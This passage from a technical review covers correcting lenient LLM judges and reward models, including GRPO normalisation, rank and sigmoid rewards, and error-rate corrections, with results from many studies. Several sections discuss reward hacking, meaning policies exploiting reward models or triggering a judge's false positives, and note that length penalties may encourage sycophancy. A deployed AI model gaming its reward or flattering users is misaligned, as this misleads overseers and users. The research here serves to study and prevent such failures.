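$$r = \sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

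They fitted $a$ and $b$ once, on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, and got $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$. Since $a$ is so close to 1, the correction is almost a pure offset. The offset is also close to the one prior correction would give a judge that assumed an even split, which is $\log(0.36/0.64) = -0.58$ because 36% of the labeled answers were correct.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and measured the judge's calibration error on the policy's 25,600 answers. This error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of correct answers. The judge's error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge with the same base model. Both judges were calibrated the same way, so the difference must come from how FuturixAI trained the first one.

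On these answers, the average reward was below the true accuracy for both judges, by 0.04 to 0.06 for FuturixAI's judge and 0.09 to 0.13 for the ordinary one. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the error changed direction, and FuturixAI's judge gave an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct. This pattern is expected from prior correction, because an offset fitted where 36% of answers are correct is too strict for a policy that succeeds more often and too lenient for one that succeeds less often.

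The better calibration improved the policy only a little, if at all.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge, calibrated | 76.8% |
| Verified answers | 76.9% |

The 95% interval for the difference between the two judges is −0.5 to 3.1 points. Since GRPO cancels most of a shared offset, any gain had to come mainly from better ranking. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong, so better ranking could not help. FuturixAI's judge ranked answers better in the mixed groups. When only one answer was correct, it gave that answer the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge.

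The study has only one training run per reward. It also has no run with an uncalibrated version of the same judge, so it can't show whether the calibration itself helped.

An offset fitted on one subject can reduce or increase error on others, depending on the judge. The correction fitted on mathematics lowered the calibration error of FuturixAI's judge on science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code, but raised the ordinary judge's error on all four. For code, refitting the correction with 100 labeled answers reduced the error of FuturixAI's judge from 0.142 to 0.090.

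### Corrections that strengthen another bias

Removing a reward for one feature can push the policy towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
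| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty makes answers sound more confident by discouraging hedging.

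A simple model in the paper shows how this can happen. The reward is the sum of length, a second bias and real quality, and these features follow a normal distribution in the reference model's answers. Removing length from the reward then changes the policy's average for feature $j$ by

$$-\frac{\Sigma_{\text{length},\,j}}{\beta}$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{length},j}$ is the covariance between length and feature $j$ in the reference model's answers. If its longer answers are also more accurate, removing the reward for length lowers accuracy. A fixed test set can have different covariances, so it may not reveal the problem. The paper proves that the same correction can help with one reference model and do harm with another, even though every score computed on the test set is identical.

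Response length varies with other biases in practice. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although their training experiment showed no significant change in it.

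The experiment is weaker evidence against estimated corrections such as the post-hoc method. It used fixed penalties instead of estimating the reward model's length bias, so the largest penalty may have been too large. Shorter answers might also be less accurate because they contain less reasoning, not because optimisation shifted towards confidence. The experiment tested only one small policy and one reward model.

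The paper also defines substitution broadly, as any change in another bias, in either direction, without an improvement in real quality. The proof classifies a constructed example as harmful substitution even though the second bias falls. The proof also requires test answers that differ from the reference model's. If the test answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is known, a developer can predict the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. These predictions become unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference model rarely writes.

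Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution, mostly because of missing measurements. Five corrections showed a drop in real quality in at least one setting. Studies of twelve others reported better policies but did not fully check for changes in other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with best-of-N or a short training run on at least two reference models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

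## Normalising scores within a prompt or a group

Subtracting an offset moves every score by the same amount, while normalisation also rescales the differences between scores, sometimes unevenly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores. Other methods replace a score with its rank among reference answers, or pass it through a function that flattens at the extremes. These methods can remove an offset shared by all answers to a prompt, but they can also make a trivial difference count as much as a large one.

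### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

If a judge's scores for one prompt change from $r$ to $ar+b$, with $a$ positive, GRPO's advantages stay the same, because subtracting the group mean removes $b$ and dividing by the group standard deviation removes $a$. This helps when a lenient judge squeezes real differences into the top of its scale. The drawback is that the advantages no longer show the absolute size of the differences.

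| Four scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 1.73 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |
| 4.9, 4.9, 4.9, 4.8 | 0.043 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 four times |

The judge found one bad answer in the first group, whereas the tenth-of-a-point difference in the second may be chance, yet both groups produce equally large updates. Software usually adds a small constant such as 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this changes the second group's advantages by only 0.2%.

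A compressed scale also makes the update more likely to have the wrong sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this risk, assuming that a judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, an answer that deserves a score 0.2 points above the average of its group of four gets a positive advantage 99% of the time. If the judge compresses real differences tenfold but its errors stay the same size, the figure falls to 59%.

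Dividing the reward by $s$ also weakens the KL penalty, because it has roughly the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. The penalty therefore restrains the policy least on prompts where the scores barely differ.

Right-or-wrong rewards largely avoid the problem. In a group of eight, their smallest non-zero standard deviation is 0.33 and their largest is 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Li, Jiang and colleagues show in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) that this limit doesn't apply to averaged rewards. They trained models to recommend films to Reddit users, and one of their rewards was the share of repliers who had suggested a title. If 40 people replied and only one of the model's eight lists contained a suggested title, that list got almost the same advantage whether one person had suggested the title or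 all 40 had.

With this reward, one run became unstable after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But a different model trained stably once the researchers controlled the length of the lists, and dividing by each group's spread then gave slightly better recommendations than dividing by the whole batch's. The researchers therefore describe the amplification as a worst case.

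### Leaving out the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. They objected that the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. They also removed a division by answer length and used rule-based checkers, so their results do not show what removing the standard deviation does with a lenient judge.

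In the four-answer example, Dr. GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −3 in the first group and +0.025 and −0.075 in the second, which restores the fortyfold difference. But the update then depends on the judge's scale. If a lenient judge compresses real differences into a tenth of the range, the updates are a tenth as large. A higher learning rate can make up for this only if the judge compresses every prompt's scores by the same factor.

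Leaving out division by the group's standard deviation also shrinks the advantages from right-or-wrong rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer differs from the rest, the advantages shrink almost threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

The loss is greatest on very hard and very easy prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to $s$ under GRPO and to $s^2$ under Dr. GRPO. Other things being equal, a group with one correct answer in eight gets 66% of the update of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. In the paper's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

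Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch is a compromise that removes the overall scale of the scores but keeps the difference in spread between groups. If the first two groups in the example formed a batch, the first would get advantages of +0.82 and −2.45, and the second +0.02 and −0.06.

*AlphaBet* (2026) tested GRPO's division on graded rewards by training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events. The researchers trained it with and without the division under each of two scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. The division made the probabilities worse under both rules, mainly by making them too extreme, but did not significantly change how often the model's top prediction was correct.

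For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the policy's forecasts cluster around 80%. Under the Brier score, which penalises squared error, a slightly higher forecast gains a little if the event happens and loses four times as much if it does not. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the two effects balance and the forecast stays at 80%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, so the more common outcome dominates and forecasts drift towards 100%.

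The rewards in *AlphaBet* came from real outcomes, not from a judge. None of these experiments changed a judge's leniency while keeping its ranking of answers fixed, which would be a direct test.

### Groups with equal scores

When all the answers in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight. For a judge that accepts a share $q$ of the answers to a prompt, the chance of a unanimous group is

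$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

If half the answers are good, a perfect judge gives every answer the same verdict in under 1% of groups of eight. The typical judge of student feedback described earlier accepts 85.5% of the answers and gives every answer the same verdict in 29% of groups.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every response has the same score and samples more prompts to replace them. If 44% of groups are discarded, it has to sample about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps. When Li and colleagues added this kind of filter to their film recommender, each training step took three times as long, and the share of suggested titles that the model found rose by only about 0.2 percentage points.

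The groups that survive the filter are also unrepresentative. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses the resulting bias and shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales it without removing it. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the answers to a prompt. An accepted answer is then only 0.05 above the average reward. In the groups of eight that survive, it is 0.145 above the group's average, because the filter has removed every group without a rejection.

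The filter does not help with near-ties either. It would drop a group with four scores of 5 but keep a group with scores of 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.8, and the division would still give that second group a full-sized update.

Another remedy is to average a judge's possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, as *RewardVerse* did with video ratings. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes using this average instead of the most likely grade. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. The most likely grade for both is 5, but their averages are 4.9 and 4.6. The log-odds reward in *RLBFF* applies a similar idea to "yes" and "no".

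This method requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it can worsen the amplification because it turns ties into small differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. If GRPO used the video pairs in *RewardVerse* as groups, almost every pair would get advantages of +1 and −1, however small the difference.

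Asking the judge to rank the answers also breaks ties. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the stronger of two judges gave so many scores of 0 and 9 that half of the pairs tied, but only 2.7% tied when it ranked them. Both judges were more accurate when comparing answers than when scoring them. However, every method was close to chance on pairs of nearly equal quality, so the way those ties were broken was mostly noise.

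The reward in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score for a model's reasoning with a test of whether its plan works. The paper proves that if the reasoning score is constant, GRPO ranks the answers by the test alone, and concludes that a nearly constant score has nearly the same effect. That conclusion holds only when the test results differ. If all four plans work and the reasoning scores are 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96, the last answer again gets a normalised score of −1.73.

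### Ranks among reference answers

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) replaces each score with a rank. Before training, the reference model writes a set of answers to each prompt. The reward for a new answer is the share of these that it outscores, with a tie counting as half. An answer that beats 70 of 100 reference answers and ties with 10 gets 0.75. The rank depends only on the order of the scores, including ties, so ranking also corrects scales that are more compressed at the top than at the bottom, which dividing by the standard deviation cannot do.

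The researchers measured how much the scale varied by scoring 100 answers to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They plotted the scores against their ranks, so evenly spread scores would form a straight line. On most prompts the scores clearly departed from the line, by varying amounts. They call this miscalibration, but the result is evidence only that the scales are uneven. It doesn't show that the model is lenient, because they compared its scores with its own ranking and not with human judgement.

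At a given KL divergence, policies trained on these ranks had higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness than policies trained with the other methods tested, and similar win rates on summarisation. Scores from a larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, determined the wins. A version of GRPO with 100 answers per prompt performed about as well as training on the ranks.

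Scoring the reference answers took about 29% of the training time in a run of 80 epochs, which implies 77% for a run of 10. Even 100 reference answers give only a rough rank. Under the paper's guarantee, there is a 95% probability that every estimated rank for a given prompt is within 0.14 of the true one.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, as the division does. If 90 of 100 reference answers score 5 and the rest score 4.9, a new answer that scores 5 gets a rank of 0.55, and one that scores 4.9 gets 0.05. Ranks also show only relative quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which rescales tightly bunched scores within each group, warns that rescaling alone could give an answer full credit even when every answer in the group fails an essential requirement.

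### Sigmoids around a reference score

A sigmoid limits how much reward a very high score can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose

$$r' = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, $r'$ is the predicted probability that the new answer beats the reference. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages $r'$ over several reference answers, though one worked about as well as ten.

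Subtracting the reference score matters because the sigmoid is steepest at zero. Suppose two answers score 1 and 2 and the reference scores 1. The centred rewards are 0.50 and 0.73, and they stay the same if the scorer adds 5 to every score. Without the subtraction, adding 5 would shrink the gap between the two rewards from 0.15 to 0.0016, because both scores would lie where the curve is almost flat.

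Fu and colleagues compared centred and uncentred versions of several such curves by training Gemma2-2B with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a learned critic. The centred versions consistently had higher win rates. The team then compared PAR with other ways of transforming the reward. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, as judged by another language model.

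| Reward | Win rate after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Running mean subtracted, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Removing the scores' average and scale did not prevent the collapse. Neither did clipping, perhaps because the clipping limits rise with the scores. The baseline was easy to beat because the KL penalty was only 0.005. In a separate test with raw scores, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

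The sigmoid flattens near the top, which is useful when very high scores are unreliable. In these experiments, the reward model's predicted preference tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8 and then became less reliable. At a sigmoid output of 0.95, a small increase in the raw score raises the output about a fifth as much as it does at 0.5.

PAR made less difference under GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, at 84% compared with 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps PPO mainly by stabilising the critic, which GRPO does not have. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening. If three answers score 5 points above the reference and a fourth scores 4 points above it, the sigmoid turns these scores into 0.993 and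 0.982, but the advantages are still +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth.

### Why normalisation keeps ranking errors

Dividing scores, converting them to ranks and applying a sigmoid all preserve the order of answers to the same prompt, though they can create ties. They therefore cannot make a good answer outscore a bad one that originally scored higher.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar and colleagues added "Sure" to the start of the preferred answers in their training data, then tested reward models on pairs where the worse answer began with it. The calibrated model was more accurate than the uncalibrated one, which is puzzling because ranking answers within a prompt can't change which of two answers scores higher. The gain must have come from something else, such as a difference in how they trained the two models.

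GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can even amplify a ranking error. Suppose a judge gives three correct answers 4.9 each and a fluent wrong answer 5. Subtracting only the mean gives the wrong answer an advantage of 0.075, but the division raises it to 1.73.

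## Correcting scores with measured error rates

A developer can leave a lenient judge as it is, measure how often it errs, and correct the totals. This requires a calibration set, a sample of answers with both human labels and the judge's verdicts. The correction works well for averages, such as the share of a system's answers that are good. It helps much less in reinforcement learning, where GRPO's normalisation removes most of its effect.

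### Recovering the share of good answers

If a share $x$ of a system's answers are good, a judge accepts a share $y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-x)$ of them. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{y-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} = \frac{y+\text{TNR}-1}{J}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive tests differs from the share of people who are ill.

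The judge in the worked example, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, accepted 94.4% of the answers. The formula gives $(0.94425-0.75)/0.21 = 0.925$, the true share of good answers. But this judge's expected acceptance rate ranges only from 75%, when every answer is bad, to 96%, when every answer is good. The formula rescales those 21 points to 100, so an error of one point in the acceptance rate changes the result by 4.8 points. If chance raised the acceptance rate to 97%, the formula would give an impossible 104.8%.

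Errors in the measured rates also affect this result. Overstating the TPR by one point lowers it by about 4 points, while overstating the TNR by one point raises it by only 0.3. The TPR has the greater effect because it measures how the judge scores good answers, and most of the answers are good.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to language models and show that the same judge can overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. In their example, a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones would report 48% for a system with 30% good answers, and 87% for a system with 95%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel when 75% of the answers are good.

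### How many human labels the correction needs

The uncertainty of the corrected figure comes from the judged answers and from the calibration set. If the judge grades $n$ answers and the calibration set contains $m_0$ bad and $m_1$ good ones, an approximate 95% interval is

$$x \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{J}\sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)}{n}+(1-x)^2\,\frac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0}+x^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}$$

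Lee and colleagues refine this interval for small samples by adding a few imaginary acceptances and rejections to the counts and slightly shifting its centre. In their simulations, the refined interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw acceptance rate almost never did, except when the judge's errors nearly cancelled.

For the judge in the example, 1,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad answers give a margin of about 18 points. Using 170 good and 30 bad answers for calibration instead would cut it to about 16. Lee and colleagues choose the split by labeling a small pilot sample first. But if people labeled 200 of the system's own answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be only 3.7 points.

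Correcting a judge therefore beats plain human evaluation only when the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues derive that if a judge grades unlimited answers and has equal TPR and TNR, both must exceed about 85% (a J above 0.71). Even when both rates are 90%, the judge reduces uncertainty only for systems with between 17% and 83% good answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

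The calculation covers one system, though. A developer can reuse a calibration set for many systems if the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas human evaluation needs new labels for each system.

Lee and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the human votes for calibration. The raw estimates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. With some judges, the correction also improved the ranking of the models. This improvement must have come from measuring the judge's errors separately for each model, because applying the same error rates to every model would have left the ranking unchanged.

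Rogan and Gladen's formula needs only the judge's error rates to be the same in the calibration and test sets. Other corrections need the two sets to be more alike. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's acceptance rate on the test set and adds the average human label minus the average verdict in the calibration set. It can have less random error than Rogan and Gladen's formula, but it fails if the two sets have different base rates. If half the answers in the calibration set are good, the judge in the example accepts 85.5% of that set, so the method subtracts 35.5 points from the raw 94.4% and gives 58.9% instead of 92.5%.

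Lee and colleagues extend the formula to judges with more than two grades by replacing the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each verdict to answers of each true grade. If the judge's errors depend on a feature such as answer length, a developer can correct the scores for short and long answers separately and then average the results.

### Vetoes and a joint regression

Jain and colleagues tested three ways to combine their 14 judges of feedback on students' code. For the six models whose comments experts had labeled, they compared each method's estimate of the share of valid comments with the experts' figure.

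A majority vote was wrong by up to 14.8 points. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, often because a judge had not reproduced the comment or the required format correctly. Each missing verdict counted against the comment. After the researchers repaired most of these gaps, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

A veto rule, which rejects a comment when at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, estimated each model's share of valid comments to within 2.8 points, and missing verdicts hardly affected it. However, the rule rejected only 30.9% of invalid comments, while accepting 95.5% of valid ones. At those rates, its two kinds of error cancel when about 94% of comments are valid, and five of the six models had valid shares between 92.8% and 95.4%. For a model with 50% valid comments, the rule would report about 82%. The researchers also needed human labels to choose the four-vote threshold.

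The regression models the errors directly. It applies the acceptance-rate formula to each model $i$ and judge $j$, which gives

$$P_{ij} = \text{FPR}_j + J_j\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the share of the model's comments that are valid. With 14 models and 14 judges, 196 observed rates have to determine 42 unknowns. An optimiser looks for values that reproduce the observed rates, with penalties for departing from the known human results. The penalty on the true negative rates has the largest weight.

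Without any human labels, the regression's average error was as high as 15.8 points. The acceptance rates alone can't determine the overall level of the $g_i$, because raising every $g_i$ and adjusting each judge's error rates to compensate can fit the data equally well. Human labels for one model's comments reduced the error to about that of the veto, and labels for five models' comments reduced it to 1.2 points.

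The regression's error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it looks beside the veto's 2.8, because 2.8 is the largest of six errors and 1.2 is an average. Each test calibrated the regression on five of the six labeled models, which left only one to test it on. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five, without using a judge, would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, but labeling the five models added for this study took about 200 person-hours.

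The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades, but the veto results suggest they differ. Although 86.5% of GPT-4's comments were valid, the veto rule should have accepted about 92% of them at its overall error rates. The share it accepted was actually within 2.8 points of the valid share, so it probably caught more of GPT-4's invalid comments than its overall rate implies. About a third of these invalid comments referred to code that did not exist, compared with 15% for the other five models, and such mistakes may be easier to detect.

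### Correcting graded scores

For ratings on a scale, the correction is a function that estimates the human score from the judge's score. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight line with a flexible curve for this function.

The line predicts a human score of $\alpha+\beta j$ from the judge's score $j$, where $\alpha$ corrects the overall level and $\beta$ corrects a scale that is too compressed or too stretched. A Bayesian method starts with a weak prior that the judge needs no correction, updates it with labeled answers, and gives an uncertainty for each corrected score. The hierarchical version estimates lines for several grading criteria together, so labels for the other criteria can help estimate the line for a criterion with only five labeled answers.

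The flexible method, called score transport, uses a small neural network to move each score gradually from the judge's scale to the human one. Morandi trained it on pairs consisting of a judge score and a human score for the same answer. Matching the two distributions without pairs, by replacing the judge's 90th-percentile score with the human 90th-percentile score and so on, would give a realistic distribution even if the judge scored answers at random.

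Morandi tested both methods on ratings from 1 to 5, using a judge whose scores averaged 0.71 points too high. With either 100 or 1,500 labeled answers, both methods brought the average within 0.08 points of the reference. With 100, the line reproduced the distribution of reference scores better, and the two methods had similar errors on individual answers. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.320 points, compared with 0.359 for the line. The line improves little after 30 to 50 labeled answers, because it stays straight no matter how much data is used to fit it.

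Morandi created an artificial judge for this test by distorting GPT-4's ratings with a curve that no straight line can fit, which guaranteed that a flexible method would perform better with enough data. With a real judge, the network might need a different number of labels before it outperforms the simpler method, or might never be worth using. The experiments also covered only one criterion, so they did not test the hierarchical sharing.

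Neither method changes which of two answers scores higher. A line with a positive slope preserves order. The network does too, because the network solves a one-dimensional differential equation whose paths cannot cross. The corrected scores are useful for reports and fixed thresholds, but best-of-N sampling would pick the same answers with or without the correction.

### Correcting many groups at once

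A judge's probabilities can be correct on average but wrong for each kind of answer. Suppose a judge estimates a 70% chance that people will prefer the first of two answers, whether it is longer or shorter than the second. People actually prefer it 60% of the time when it is longer and 80% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the judge's estimate is correct on average but off by 10 percentage points in each case.

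Multicalibration requires the scores to be correct within many overlapping groups at once. Let $f$ be the judge's probability that people prefer the first answer, and let $Y$ be 1 if they do and 0 if not. For each group $g$ and each band of probabilities $I$, the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y-f \mid \text{group } g,\; f\in I\,\right]$$

should be close to zero. A typical algorithm finds a group and band where the error is clearly not zero, adjusts the scores there, and repeats. *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to LLM judges in a method called CaLLM, with groups defined by features such as the answers' order, length and model family.

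CaLLM can also reduce biases that nobody has named. It searches for errors using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The paper bounds the bias that remains in an unnamed group. One term in the bound is the product of how much of the judge's error the embedding misses and how much of the group's membership it misses, so the term is small if either amount is small. If both are large, the bias can remain even after perfect calibration on the embedding, and the remedy is to add a feature that names the group, such as "the first answer is longer". The guarantee is still weak for rare groups, because the bound divides by how common the group is.

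Correcting a probability changes the verdict only if it moves the probability across 50%. The paper shows that accuracy improves if the corrected probabilities for the pairs whose verdicts change are far enough from 50% to outweigh the remaining calibration error. On five preference benchmarks, CaLLM reduced calibration error in both named and unnamed groups and predicted human preferences better.

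CaLLM has an advantage over the post-hoc length correction of Huang and colleagues because it uses human labels to estimate how much of a long answer's higher score is deserved. Huang and colleagues had to assume that long answers are no better than short ones. CaLLM's adjustment also depends on the answers' features, so it can change which answer wins, unlike a single curve applied to every score.

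### Backward correction of rewards

A developer can also apply Rogan and Gladen's formula to each reward during training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a backward correction. It replaces the verdict $r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the judge that accepts 96% of good answers and rejects 25% of bad ones, the corrected reward is 1.19 for an accepted answer and −3.57 for a rejected one. Good answers then average exactly 1 and bad ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect judge. But individual rewards are very noisy, because three in four bad answers still get 1.19.

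If the error rates are the same for every answer, the correction only subtracts one constant from each score and divides by another. GRPO's normalisation cancels both steps, so the advantages don't change.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) points out this cancellation and proposes two ways around it. One uses Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. The other divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without judging errors.

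They estimated the error rates of two reward models on a fifth of the GSM8K training problems and then trained small policies with Dr. GRPO. The third column of the table follows from their estimates.

| Policy | Reward model | $1/J$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 2.2 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 1.7 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 2.2 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
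| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 1.7 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

These gains do not show that the correction taught the policy to better distinguish good answers from bad ones. As in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, random errors shrink the learning signal without changing its average direction, and the correction restores its size. With these fixed error rates, multiplying the raw rewards by 1.7 or 2.2 would give the same updates as the correction. A developer could get the same effect without measuring error rates by taking larger steps and weakening the KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that mistakes in the estimated rates affect only the scale of the update.

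With a reward model that accepted 53% of bad programs, the correction raised accuracy on code only slightly, from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama-3.2-1B.

El Mansouri and colleagues' runs with ordinary GRPO give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. According to their theory, the backward correction alone should change nothing in these runs, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Since the runs should be equivalent, the 3.7-point fall is better explained by chance or a detail of the software, though they take it as confirmation that the correction also needs their adjusted standard deviation. The full method gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over no correction, which is less than that fall.

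Even the full method multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number. If the judge wrongly accepts a bad answer in a mixed group, that answer still gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

### Forward correction of rewards

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate, $1-\text{TPR}$. To see how this can work, give every accepted answer a weight of $1-\text{TPR}$ and every rejected answer a weight of $-\text{TPR}$. The average weights are

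$$\text{good: } \text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})-(1-\text{TPR})\text{TPR} = 0$$

$$\text{bad: } \text{FPR}(1-\text{TPR})-(1-\text{FPR})\text{TPR} = -J$$

On average, training leaves good answers alone and penalises bad ones, whatever the false positive rate. These weights equal the raw reward minus the true positive rate, so they too differ from the raw reward only by a uniform offset. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. Since a uniform offset does not change the average update, any gain must come from something else, such as less noise or error rates that vary between answers.

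Most of the reported gains involve good answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejections to a small language model. When the false rejections depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the result from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains over the rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. A lenient judge instead accepts bad answers, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of either team's method against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

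A correction with fixed rates also can't handle errors that depend on the question. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines answer keys that contain the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such data even with the true noise rates. When half the data were wrong, none of the improved algorithms in the study beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean data.

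### Learning from rejections alone

For a judge with a TPR of 96%, the forward weights are +0.04 for an accepted answer and −0.96 for a rejected one, so almost all the learning comes from rejections. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) drop the reward for accepted answers in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. Their method, NOPO, suits checks that can prove an answer wrong but not right, such as unit tests.

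The table shows how four checks performed on answers from Qwen3-4B before training.

| Problems | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public unit tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO | Public unit tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and domain rules | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | The model as its own judge | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

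NOPO makes rejected answers less likely, using a loss that depends on how the policy's probability for an answer compares with the reference model's:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

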